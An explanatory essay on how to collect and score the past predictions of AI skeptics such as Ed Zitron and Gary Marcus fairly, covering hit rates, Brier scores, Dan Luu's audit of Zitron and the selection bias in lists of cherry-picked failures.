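# Testing the track record of AI skeptics: how to collect and score a commentator's past predictions fairly

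## What it means to test a commentator's record

An AI skeptic is a commentator who doubts claims about AI's abilities, its reliability or its business prospects. The best-known skeptics publish constantly, and much of what they publish is about the future, such as which companies will fail and what the next models will still get wrong. An audit is a systematic collection and scoring of one person's past predictions. Before the AI boom, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades scoring the forecasts of political experts. In 2026, several writers audited AI skeptics.

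Readers usually come to this question after hearing someone claim that a particular skeptic has always been right or always been wrong. Two skeptics come up often in such claims.

Ed Zitron is an English-born writer who settled in Las Vegas, founded a public relations company, and started the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* in 2020 and the podcast *Better Offline* in 2024, according to the radio station KNPR (2025). The programme notes of *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) describe him as among the first to call AI a financial bubble. Zitron (2026) reported in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* that by August 2026 he had nearly 115,000 subscribers, and the premium newsletter and podcast had become his business.

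Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought, according to the author's note to *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). His objection is technical and much older than ChatGPT. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described training small neural networks in the 1990s to copy even numbers and finding that they failed systematically on odd ones. In 2022 he argued that making such networks bigger would not produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area).

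Admirers and detractors of Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron both talk about the two men's records. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus reported that memes declaring him right were everywhere. A Guardian interview, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, cast Zitron as the loner who "saw all this coming", while simianwords, a commenter on Hacker News, collected Zitron quotations to show how badly they had aged. Heer (2026) complained in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* of a wide gap between what Zitron writes and what people remember of it, which is a good reason to go back to the texts. People who did so reached very different verdicts on the two men. The blogger Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* found Zitron wrong on roughly everything, while davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* based its verdict on 2,218 extracted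 claims.

### Three separate doubts

A skeptic may doubt what AI models can do at all, how reliably they do it, or whether selling them will be profitable. These doubts are separate, as Marcus insists in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Someone can doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI and that the business model will work, yet still think the tools are powerful, unreliable and therefore dangerous. Marcus was answering the journalist Casey Newton, who had associated him with the view that language models would soon fade as NFTs did. He replied that he expects AGI to come, but not soon, and language models to survive as one tool among many.

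Evidence can bear on one of a skeptic's doubts without bearing on the others. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing", argued that the AI could not have done it alone, and asked why the news was not rescuing the stock market. Whether or not that argument is right, the proof is strong evidence against any prediction that language models would never contribute to serious mathematics. It is almost no evidence about how often chatbots invent citations, or about OpenAI's finances. Luu makes the converse point that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, different people would get rich, but the models would keep their abilities.

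So a single score for how right a skeptic has been is probably an average over three subjects. An auditor should score each subject separately where there are enough predictions to do so.

### Telling a prediction from its neighbours

A prediction is a statement about the future. Predictions can be hard to pick out of a skeptic's prose because they may sit in the same sentence as complaints, insults and descriptions of the present.

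In his 2025 essay *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron wrote that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) do not work and never will. The first claim is about the present, and anyone could have checked it that day, while the second is a prediction. Just before that, he wrote that he hates the waste and the damage to the planet, which is a value judgment that no future event could make true or false.

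Reasoning is harder to separate from a prediction. The Miami Herald (2026) reported Zitron's statement that OpenAI's collapse will be a direct result of its loss-making subscriptions, its poor advertising revenue and the lack of a measurable return for customers. The prediction is that OpenAI will collapse, and the rest explains why. If the company collapsed because of a lawsuit instead, most auditors would mark the prediction true and the reasoning wrong, though a strict one could argue that the cause was part of the prediction.

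Some present-tense statements can be read as forecasts. In 2024 Zitron wrote that he saw "no signs" that the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could do significantly more than it already did. Taken literally, the sentence describes only what he saw at the time, but simianwords reads it as a forecast and points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived afterwards. Either reading is defensible, but an auditor must choose one before seeing the outcome and use the same reading for skeptics and optimists.

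By contrast, Zitron told KNPR in July 2025 that the models' abilities had been the same for about two years. This was wrong, since reasoning models had come out in the meantime, but it was a factual error and not a failed prediction, because it made no claim about the future. Luu keeps such errors out of the list of predictions. They matter for judging a commentator, but they belong in a fact-check.

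Praise for a commentator needs the same sorting. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a reader's list of things Zitron is right about: the AI companies' revenue is unlikely to grow enough to pay for their commitments, managers who don't understand AI are pushing it on their staff, and an overbuilt data-centre industry might set off an economic crisis. The claim about managers describes the present, and the other two concern events that have not happened yet. "Right" here means that the reader agrees with Zitron, which is a fair thing to say but adds nothing to his track record.

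Even a clean record of outcomes does not show how well a commentator reasoned. Someone who predicts that a fair die will not land on six has reasoned well but will be wrong one time in six, while someone who predicts a six because of a dream will sometimes be right. Luu similarly says that a person could reason sensibly and still end up with Zitron's exact record, and that another could be right every time through luck or an intuition they cannot put into words. A few hundred rolls of the die would show which person reasoned well. But a commentator may have made only thirty predictions that anyone can score, and many of those may depend on a single event, such as a market crash, so luck remains a plausible explanation for a long time.

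An auditor can also grade the commentator's reasoning separately. Luu did this for the programmer Steve Yegge, and rated him above his raw score because his predictions were well argued and pointed in the right direction. The risk is that auditors can easily find good reasons behind the wrong predictions of people they like.

### The steps of an audit

An audit has seven steps, and a different error can enter at each.

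1. Define the sampling frame, the full body of writing and speech that will supply the predictions. For Zitron this means a weekly premium newsletter that usually runs to between 10,000 and 18,000 words, plus free essays, a podcast and a great many interviews. An auditor who starts from famous quotations instead inherits the bias of whoever made them famous.

2. Extract every statement about the future, with its date and enough context to read it properly. The classic error is the lost condition: "the company will fail unless it raises money" goes into the spreadsheet as "the company will fail".

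3. Merge repeats, so that each distinct claim counts once. If the auditor skips this, one bad forecast in forty newsletters turns into forty misses. A new date does make a new claim, however. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 promised something similar for the end of 2027. Merging those two would erase a miss.

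4. Discard what nobody can score. A scorable prediction is a statement about the future that some possible observation by some date would show to be false. Marcus told Hoffmann that the atmosphere around AI would change, "I just don't know when", and that fails the test. The error to fear is uneven strictness, with vague successes going in the bin and vague failures staying on the list, or the reverse.

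5. Resolve each remaining prediction, that is, decide whether it came true, came false or is still open. Here the auditor may bend the wording to fit the outcome. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, Zitron once answered "No later than Q2 2026", in an exchange that Tsai reproduces; the date is perfectly clear, and "pop" is not.

6. Aggregate the verdicts into a score. A pile of safe successes can bury a few bold failures, and the bold ones are usually what made the commentator famous.

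7. Compare the score with a baseline, the score that a simple rule or another forecaster would get on the same questions. Scores are much more informative for ranking forecasters than in isolation, as Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, remarks in the discussion below the essay. If the baseline comes from easier questions, though, the comparison is unfair from the start.

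Most disputes arise at the resolving step, because so many defences of a skeptic come down to "not wrong, just early". Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, objects to the saying that being early is the same as being wrong, which people who call a bubble hear all the time. This is a fair complaint about investors' folklore, but an auditor can simply score the prediction as written. If it comes true after its stated date, the auditor can record it as a miss, perhaps a near miss. If it had no date, it cannot be called early, because it was never due at a particular time.

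Even after a careful audit, an archive of essays falls short of a proper forecasting record. Jotto999, writing about the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks for forecasts that the forecaster registered in advance, that are clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened, that carry probabilities, and that are numerous enough to rule out a fluke. A financial pundit who always says that trouble is brewing and takes credit for every sell-off does not meet this standard. An auditor can come closer to it by using dated newsletters, which are roughly equivalent to advance registration, discarding vague statements, and reading a lot of the commentator's work, but cannot recover probabilities that the commentator never gave.

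Being this strict also excludes some relevant evidence. Marcus's experiment with even and odd numbers is evidence about his judgment, but no prediction score will include it because it was a finding, not a forecast.

### Hit rate and Brier score

The hit rate is the share of resolved predictions that came true, or hits divided by the total of hits and misses. It excludes open predictions.

The Brier score also uses the forecaster's confidence. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

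Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of resolved predictions, pᵢ is the stated probability of prediction i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

Take two invented commentators, Alice and Bob, who make the same three predictions about an AI company.

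| Prediction | Outcome | Alice's probability | Alice's squared gap | Bob's probability | Bob's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will raise its prices this year | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| It will lose its chief executive | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| It will run out of money | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | | 0.14 |

Alice and Bob both have a hit rate of two in three. But Alice's Brier score is slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by assigning 50% to every question, and Bob's is much better. Almost all of Alice's penalty comes from the 80% probability she gave to a bankruptcy that didn't happen.

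A commentator can also improve a Brier score by adding predictions that are bound to come true. Suppose Alice adds 97 of these, such as that the company will either cover its costs or fail to, and gives each a 99.99% probability. Her score drops from 0.27 to about 0.008 and her hit rate rises to 99%, though she knows no more about the company than before. Luu raises this problem about predictions that are nearly true by definition. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) contains a related warning that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate, meaning those about things that usually happen.

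Commentators rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so an auditor can usually compute only a hit rate. An offer to bet gives some further evidence of how confident a commentator is. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each of the two predictions about superhuman AI and heard nothing back. But from an offer to bet at even odds, we can infer only that the bettor thinks the chance of winning is above one half.

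When a commentator gives no probability, an auditor can infer one from the wording, but the number is then the auditor's judgment. Luu does this, and puts some of Zitron's failed predictions at "6 9s" of confidence, or 99.9999%. Tone does carry some information. Someone who calls a forecast absurd cannot later claim to have meant 60%, and an auditor who ignores tone penalizes the most emphatic commentators too little. But a miss at 70% adds 0.49 to the sum of squared gaps and a miss at 99% adds 0.98, so reading a prediction as "very confident" rather than "fairly confident" doubles the penalty. Going from 99% to six nines adds only another 0.02. Zitron swears and Marcus writes like a professor, so part of any difference between their scores would come from their styles.

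The auditor also loses the chance to check calibration, which is whether the things a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If the auditor guesses the probabilities from a commentator's tone, a bad result could mean that the commentator was overconfident or that the auditor misread him, and the auditor can't tell which from the data. An auditor who still wants to use tone can at least score everything twice, using a mild and then a harsh reading of the language, and see whether the ranking of commentators changes.

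## One reader's audit: Dan Luu on Ed Zitron

In the simplest kind of audit, one reader checks a commentator's past predictions, as Dan Luu did with Ed Zitron's. Luu announced the result on Mastodon on 1 September 2026, and Heer was citing the audit two days later. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* concludes that Zitron's past predictions about both money and technology "have generally been wrong", and that the reasoning behind them was worse than the record.

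### Luu's interests and his reason for starting

Luu says he was on four hours of sleep, minding some AI agents working on another task, when he saw a screenshot of a Reddit post listing Zitron's failed predictions. He could not tell whether whoever wrote the post had picked the predictions fairly, so he looked for himself.

Luu says that he has never held a strong position for or against AI progress. In 2015 he wrote that people were underestimating how many jobs AI could take over, but he has also criticized futurists for expecting too much. He owns shares in AI companies through index funds and has some early-stage investments that involve relatively little AI. He does not work for an AI lab or for a company whose main business is supplying one, though he once applied to a lab and failed the phone interview. After he published the audit, several people wrote to him claiming that he worked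 at Nvidia, but he does not. He did once work at Google, which Zitron criticizes, and he mentions this when discussing Google's search engine.

Zitron has more at stake. His newsletter and podcast have become his business, and in 2025 he was still working as a publicist for mostly technology clients, some of them in AI (Longreads, 2025). Either man's finances could influence judgment calls, such as how to read a vague sentence, though not facts, such as how many people use a Google product. An audit by one person contains many judgment calls.

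### How Luu drew his list

When Luu reviewed futurists in 2022, he read whole books and usually stopped only when an author kept repeating the same point. He thinks Zitron does little except repeat himself, so under the same rule he would have stopped after a few predictions. Instead, he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour hits or misses, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to.

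Luu sometimes decided that ChatGPT had misread a post. In most of those cases, ChatGPT's reading would have made Zitron wrong, so Luu's corrections mostly helped Zitron. That suggests Luu was fair, but the list may still contain misreadings he missed. Those probably also count mostly against Zitron, and they are most likely to be in the posts Luu only skimmed.

Next, Luu removed the claims he thought nobody could usefully score. One was Zitron's claim that progress towards AGI would never happen, which is fuzzy and can't be confirmed by any particular date. Another was that a certain company would have to add subscriptions. Zitron implied that this would happen soon, so a stricter auditor might have counted a miss, but Luu left it out because Zitron set no deadline. Luu also left out near-tautologies, including the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise more money, which would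 have been an easy hit. A filter like this gives an auditor plenty of room to cheat, but at least in these examples it removed an arguable miss as well as an easy hit.

Luu documents failed predictions up to November 2025. Most of the later predictions he saw were either unfalsifiable or not yet due, and he suspects that Zitron had changed his habits. In one of the later posts, Zitron stood by a dated prediction but added that "it isn’t super useful to attach things to time", and that he would rather describe what would happen when the bubble popped. This is awkward because, in *AI Bubble 2027*, he accused the forecasters behind a well-known scenario about superhuman AI of cowardice for using invented company names, and complained that they "can't even commit to a prediction". He then set out the conditions that he believed would burst the bubble. Such conditions can help an auditor understand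 the forecaster's causal reasoning, but without a date or a threshold they can't be proven wrong, and Zitron can't earn much credit for them.

### The "dying" technology companies

Luu works through one example at length, from a talk Zitron gave in November 2024. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He also said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow, so they were forcing AI into everything in desperation. He named Google and Microsoft as further examples. Luu compares these claims with the companies' results, shown by calendar year in billions of dollars. The percentages show growth over the same period a year earlier. Alphabet is Google's parent company.

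| | Revenue 2024 | Revenue 2025 | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Operating profit 2024 | Operating profit 2025 | Operating profit, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 165 (+22%) | 201 (+22%) | 117 (+30%) | 69 (+48%) | 83 (+20%) | 42 (+10%) |
| Alphabet | 350 (+14%) | 403 (+15%) | 230 (+23%) | 112 (+33%) | 129 (+15%) | 80 (+30%) |
| Microsoft | 262 (+15%) | 305 (+17%) | 173 (+18%) | 118 (+17%) | 143 (+21%) | 79 (+19%) |

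The figure most favorable to Zitron is Meta's profit in the first half of 2026, which grew by only 10% while revenue grew by 30%, because costs were rising faster than sales. But a company whose revenue and profit are both growing is not dying in any ordinary sense.

Luu admits that somebody could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, though he thinks this would go against the spirit of the claim. He's right about the spirit, but "dying" has no deadline, so an auditor who threw out the subscription claim for lacking one should probably throw this out too. The auditor can still check the claim that these companies did not know how to grow in November 2024. All three were growing by 14% or more that year, so the claim was false when Zitron made it. Luu's longest example therefore works better as a fact-check than as a failed forecast.

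It also shows how Luu grades reasoning. Zitron's evidence about Meta was a fall in Facebook's monthly users, which he seems to have taken from Similarweb, a firm that estimates other companies' traffic from outside. In Luu's experience, such estimates give little more than a rough order of magnitude, and Meta's own figures show no sustained fall.

Zitron blamed a Google executive, Prabhakar Raghavan, for damaging the search engine by putting certain business metrics ahead of the quality of the results. Luu agrees that Google search has serious problems but doubts that one man caused them. He also points out that if Raghavan did put revenue ahead of users, Google's revenue should have gone up, at least for a while, which is the opposite of what Zitron concluded. A search engineer told Luu in 2013 that Google was going to make advertisements look more like ordinary results over several years.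 Each step would bring in a lot more money but be too small for the employees who objected to make a case against it. Even if search had stopped growing, Google also has YouTube and a cloud business.

Zitron may have been right that search got worse but wrong that Google was desperate. That distinction helps in judging his reasoning, but the case against Raghavan would not count toward a hit rate.

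### Gemini's users and Cursor's price

Two of the other predictions are much easier to score, because they come with numbers.

Google had forecast that Gemini, its AI assistant, would have 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, as that person. Gemini reached 750 million users, 50% above the forecast.

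This is a very clear miss, because the prediction had a number and a deadline, and Zitron left no doubt about which side he was on. He could hardly object that Google can inflate the number of users by building Gemini into products people already have, as Dennis Snell noticed when commenting on Luu's draft. If Google is desperate enough to put AI everywhere, as Zitron says, then it can reach almost any user number it likes, and 500 million is not absurd. Luu thinks the outcome counts against both the claim that the target was absurd and the claim that Google is desperate, since a truly desperate Google could have passed a billion. The inference about desperation is weaker, because Google may have had other reasons for holding back, such as the cost of serving so many people.

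The other prediction was about Cursor, a company that makes an AI tool for programmers. Zitron thought it was dying, had no realistic buyer and would sell at a fire-sale price. In the part of the audit that Tsai reproduces, Luu summarizes him as saying that even a $10 billion price was implausible. Cursor sold for $60 billion in 2026.

Zitron was not alone in having doubts. MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum* describes reading one of his essays when Cursor was valued at about $10 billion, and starting to wonder about the company's long-term future. But investors kept raising Cursor's valuation. The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* lists valuations of $9.9 billion in June 2025 and $29.3 billion that November, then talks at about $50 billion in April 2026, before SpaceX offered $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that two thirds of the 500 largest American companies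 were using Cursor by March 2026.

"Not plausible" and "no realistic buyer" are less precise than a user count, and the $10 billion limit is partly Luu's reading of what Zitron implied. But the outcome was six times higher than that limit, so a reader could set it at $20 billion or $40 billion and still mark the prediction as a miss.

Zitron was predicting what a buyer would pay for Cursor, so the $60 billion price counts against his prediction even if it is a symptom of the bubble and he turns out to be right about what the company is worth. Someone who believes in a bubble should expect buyers to overpay until it bursts. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence about whether there is a bubble, but better evidence that Zitron treated his low opinion of the product as a forecast of its price.

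Luu's treatment of OpenAI's own forecasts is less conclusive. He quotes Zitron calling one of them so egregious that it was surprising it was not a financial crime, and says that OpenAI has achieved it "so far". But a forecast that is on course has not yet resolved. In *Reality Check*, for example, Zitron attacked a reported OpenAI forecast of more than $125 billion in revenue in 2029, and 2026 is too early to score his disbelief. An auditor can record that the early results look bad for Zitron, but should leave the claim open.

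### Whether the models stopped improving

Luu says he included the financial predictions for completeness and cares much more about the predictions about what AI models can do. Zitron's central claim about capabilities was that the technology had nearly reached its limit. According to Luu, Zitron argued in 2024 that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would never become rarer, which would keep performance at roughly its 2024 level.

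Another reader found the same forecast independently. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* compares a Zitron essay of March 2024, which asked whether the world had reached "Peak AI", with one of April 2026. In the earlier essay, Zitron reasoned that AI would have to get a lot better to make money, and predicted repeatedly that it would not and could not. He made a milder claim in a 2024 passage that simianwords quotes, writing that generative AI "can only get 'better' in a linear fashion", which allows for steady improvement. An auditor should treat the two claims separately, because the milder one is harder to refute.

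The stronger one has failed. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported that its testers found tasks within reach that had been nearly impossible for an earlier Claude model a few weeks before. A year later, Willison (2026) wrote in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that this description had held up. He counted three significant jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents during those twelve months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over 18 months had exceeded most forecasters' expectations, including his own. Luu adds that the models have improved very rapidly in mathematics and the sciences.

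In a 2026 IT Brew interview, *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron called benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) rigged because companies train their models to do well on them. He said that what the models can actually do was "basically the same" as a year before, though they might be better at coding. Luu doesn't trust benchmarks much either, and has criticized a widely cited one as misleading, so he offers examples of work instead. He writes that with a few minutes of his own time, he can now have AI build a new regex engine (the part of a program that searches text for patterns) and use it to speed up an existing search tool. He thinks hiring people with the expertise to do this would once have cost more than a million dollars. This is one programmer's estimate, but anyone can run the finished program, and Zitron's objection to benchmarks doesn't apply to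 it.

Luu also explains why the prediction looked wrong to him at the time. In 2024 he had noticed that you could get fairly decent code by running a model in a loop where it writes code, another program compiles and tests it, and the model tries again until the tests pass. The model may hallucinate as often as before on each attempt, but the loop catches many of the mistakes. So AI systems could still improve even if Zitron had been right that hallucinations were there to stay. Luu gives a similar answer to the idea that models would stall when the internet ran out of new text. Developers can build practice environments that score a model's attempts at tasks, which produces fresh training data. Although Luu is not a machine-learning specialist, he says he thought of several ways to do this within minutes of learning what such an environment was.

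Zitron has also kept making claims about the recent past. He said in December 2024 that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were much the same as a year earlier. Luu concludes from these statements that, by Zitron's account, AI could do no more in January 2026 than in December 2023. Luu does not score them, and he notes that Zitron often contradicts himself and admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026. But they affect how an auditor should read the predictions, because someone who thinks that nothing has changed will not see that a forecast of no change has failed.

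### What one reader and a chatbot can miss

Almost any auditor would reach the same results on Gemini and Cursor. Even a reader who adored Zitron would have to report the 750 million users and the $60 billion. But to conclude that somebody is "generally" wrong, an auditor also has to know how typical these failures are, which is much harder to establish.

The audit's main weakness is that Luu could catch predictions ChatGPT had misread, by opening each linked post, but not predictions it had left out of the list. If ChatGPT tends to bring up the most discussed predictions, the list could lean toward failures, which critics like to quote, or successes, which fans like to quote, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Someone could check this fairly easily by picking twenty of Zitron's newsletters at random, extracting the predictions by hand, and seeing how many were missing from ChatGPT's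 list and how those turned out. Luu acknowledges a similar gap elsewhere, when he guesses that most of Zitron's factual statements are wrong but adds that he has not tried to sample them randomly.

Luu's state of mind may also have affected his audit. He knew whose predictions he was judging, he knew the outcomes, and he came to despise the text. The first time he watched the November 2024 talk, he closed it after 90 seconds. He writes that he finds it hard to read a long stream of bad reasoning without getting sloppy, and compares it to programming with a buggy compiler (the program that translates code for the machine). After a while you blame the compiler for every bug, even when the bug is yours. An auditor who has read thirty bad predictions may read the thirty-first less carefully and miss that it is a good one.

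He therefore thinks it "almost certain" that his audit contains multiple errors. To do the job well, he says, you would need either a reader with very unusual endurance or a team who rate the predictions independently. He doubts that anyone would go to the trouble when a quick look already shows how wrong the predictions are. A quick look is reasonable for someone deciding whether to keep reading Zitron, but it doesn't help much if you want to know whether he was wrong six times in ten or nine, or whether he did worse than other commentators.

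The audit contained at least one error. Luu had scored a prediction as being about GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025. After publication, a reader, @blueblimpms, pointed out that Zitron was probably writing about GPT-4.5, an earlier model. Luu reread the post, agreed, and changed the audit, while noting that the original statement was unclear. The error mattered because the same prediction can be true of one model and false of the next. A second rater might have caught it before publication. And if the wording was unclear enough for Luu to mistake the model, the prediction arguably should have been excluded as unscorable.

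Eight people commented on the audit or suggested corrections, and Luu asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the facts before he published it. Both found minor errors. ChatGPT found everything that Claude did and more, though it also objected to jokes. But a fact-checker works from the text it is given, so it can catch a wrong revenue figure but will probably miss a successful prediction in a newsletter that nobody opened for the audit. Zitron has also spent years attacking the makers of both models. Nothing suggests that his attacks affected the results, but his readers are bound to ask, so it may be worth repeating the search with a model from another company.

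### Replies from Zitron and his defenders

Zitron has addressed his wrong predictions in general terms. According to Heer, an interviewer for Vanity Fair asked him one question about his misses since 2024, and he answered that he had learned a lot in those two years. That could be a good answer with examples of what he had changed his mind about. Heer took it as a brush-off and called the interview soft.

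In the same interview, Zitron made a new prediction, that language models are probably "a $30 billion-a-year industry" once you remove the "insane financialization". Including a number helps, but nobody will ever observe the industry with the financialization removed. If revenue is $200 billion, he can say that $170 billion of it was never real.

In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron says he thinks people dislike him because his work is thorough and he has thought through every point, which frustrates people whose own work isn't thorough. Luu replies that readers often praise his own writing for being thorough and that he has never heard of anyone disliking it for that reason. The Facebook figure is a better reply to Zitron, because it pointed in the opposite direction from Meta's own numbers, and Luu does not see how it could have survived any fact-check.

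Luu also looked for Zitron's defenders, and believes he read every major discussion of Zitron on Hacker News and Lobsters, two forums popular with programmers. He reports the most common defences but doesn't give counts. The most common was that critics attack Zitron's style and never his arguments. Luu checked the times of the comments and found that when defenders wrote this, people had generally already pointed out specific errors in Zitron's work in the same discussions.

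Others denied that Zitron had made these statements, especially the one that language models could not improve further for fundamental reasons. The dated texts, which anyone can look up, mostly refute this. But the defenders have a small point, which Luu partly concedes, because Zitron's writing is imprecise and often implies claims without stating them. When one interviewer told him that models had clearly improved over the past year, he answered with a question, "have they?" Luu thinks Zitron's overall position makes the meaning obvious. I agree in this case, but an auditor who infers too many predictions from tone will score claims the commentator never made.

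Another defence was that the critic had refuted some points and skipped others. Luu answers that bad claims take much less effort to make than to refute. He spent more than a thousand words on one part of one talk, and estimates that 90 seconds of it would take him 30 to 60 minutes to answer even with all the facts at hand. This is a fair complaint about debating, but the objection has more force against an audit, since a skipped prediction that came true would change the score. Refuting more claims wouldn't answer the objection, but checking a random sample could, because neither Luu nor ChatGPT would then have chosen which claims to skip.

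Some of Zitron's defenders asked about the AI enthusiasts who have been wrong. Luu has also written 34,000 words on the failures of futurists, and he says that Zitron would be just as wrong if the enthusiasts had never existed. That is true of each prediction, but Luu's audit doesn't test whether Zitron is a worse guide than the enthusiasts.

The last defence of Zitron is that he is early rather than wrong. A friend of Luu's was amazed to see people say this about the claim that models had stopped improving, since it seems to imply that we'll eventually discover that the models of 2026 are no better than those of 2024. Some of the people who wrote to Luu do believe that they are no better. For anyone who disagrees with them, the claim is wrong rather than early, because the models have already improved. The defence is more plausible for Zitron's undated financial warnings. Luu allows that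 some of these companies may lose much of their value, and a crash in 2027 would make the warnings look a good deal better, though Cursor's owners would still have sold for $60 billion.

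## How the choice of claims tilts the result

Suppose a friend sends you twelve of Ed Zitron's predictions, all of them wrong, with dates and links that check out. If he made thirteen predictions in total, his hit rate is at most 8%, and if he made 300, it could be as high as 96%. You can't tell from the list which figure is closer, because your friend picked the predictions for being wrong. This is selection bias, an error that arises when someone chooses examples based on what they show.

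### Lists made by people with a side

The screenshot that prompted Luu's audit came from r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for people who want faster AI progress, and the poster seemed to share that view. Luu found that the poster had picked high-profile failures, including some of the more absurd-sounding ones. But he doubts they were unusually bad, because the duller predictions he checked had failed just as clearly.

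One item on the Reddit list was wrong. The poster said Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, which it did not. Zitron had actually predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out as a near-tautology, and points out that an honest misreading of it would look the same as a biased one. Either way, people who collect failures are prone to this mistake, because they check apparent successes closely but have little reason to reread a prediction that seems to have failed.

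On Hacker News, simianwords posted a collection of Zitron quotations so that readers could judge his track record. simianwords presents every item as a failure, but several aren't predictions. In one, Zitron reported that ChatGPT's visits in January 2024 were 11% below their peak, and took this as a sign that consumers were losing interest. simianwords replies that the number of active users has since grown ninefold. That makes Zitron look bad at reading trends, but he was describing the present. Two other items are YouTube video titles about the bubble bursting, and Zitron may not have written them.

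The collection does include some real forecasts. Zitron expected a race to the bottom among AI companies to "significantly hamper" OpenAI's revenue growth, and simianwords says the revenue has grown sixfold since. Zitron also wrote that waiting a year would not truly fix AI video. One defender answered that "fixed" meant becoming a viable business, and that the end of Sora, OpenAI's video product, proved Zitron right. Even if the defenders won every such argument, the collection would still leave out whatever simianwords didn't think worth quoting.

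Admirers make the same mistake in the other direction. YesPress calls Gary Marcus "documentably correct", and You On AI's *Gary Marcus* describes him as "vindicated by the outcome". DSHR's Blog (2026) keeps a running list of signs that the AI bubble is about to deflate. In a boom this large, some company will always be in trouble, so the list would grow whether or not a crash was coming. To learn anything from it, you would need to know whether the signs are appearing faster than in a healthy market.

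Marcus's critics have a list too. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that in January 2020 he published some easy problems that the language model GPT-2 got wrong, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Two years later GPT-3 solved most of them, and Marcus published 15 new problems that GPT-3 got wrong. One commenter praised the scholarship but said it had not changed their view of Marcus much. Marcus's own lists are selective too. He chose problems that the models failed, so his lists prove that the models made those errors but don't show how often they make errors in general.

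### Garfinkel's cherry-picked examples

A writer who lists only a commentator's failures can at least say so. In 2022, after Eliezer Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel argued that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimate more than those of other smart people who had thought about the subject for a long time.

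Garfinkel called his evidence about Yudkowsky's predictions "cherry-picked examples", and two of them were clear failures. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Others were harder to score, such as his 2008 view that a small team with little computing power could set off a sudden leap in AI.

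Garfinkel wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. In a footnote, he said that cherry-picking is normally bad but may be fair when the person is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. This defence is partly right, because a list of misses gives readers who know only about the hits a more accurate picture. But a newcomer who sees only that list will underrate the person. The Reddit poster could make the same defence, since Zitron's admirers tend to remember his successes.

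In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo objected strongly to the method. He argued that if nobody could write such a post about some other thinker, it was almost always because that thinker had never made any big claims. For people who break new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Among AI skeptics, too, a columnist who never predicts anything has no failures to collect, but that doesn't make the columnist a better guide than Marcus.

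Another critic complained that the neutral title suggested a balanced assessment. Garfinkel answered that he had flagged the selection several times, but he later admitted that he should have explained how he found the examples. Some years earlier, he had read a lot of old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and came away with the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. When he wrote the post, he used the first examples that came to mind. He had meant to present them as Yudkowsky's main belief at each stage, but realized they could easily be a biased sample. He did not want to spend the time on a thorough count, so he dropped that claim and called the examples cherry-picked.

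I think this history is more useful than the label. Garfinkel had read widely, but he chose the claims from memory, and people remember best what fits the impression they already have.

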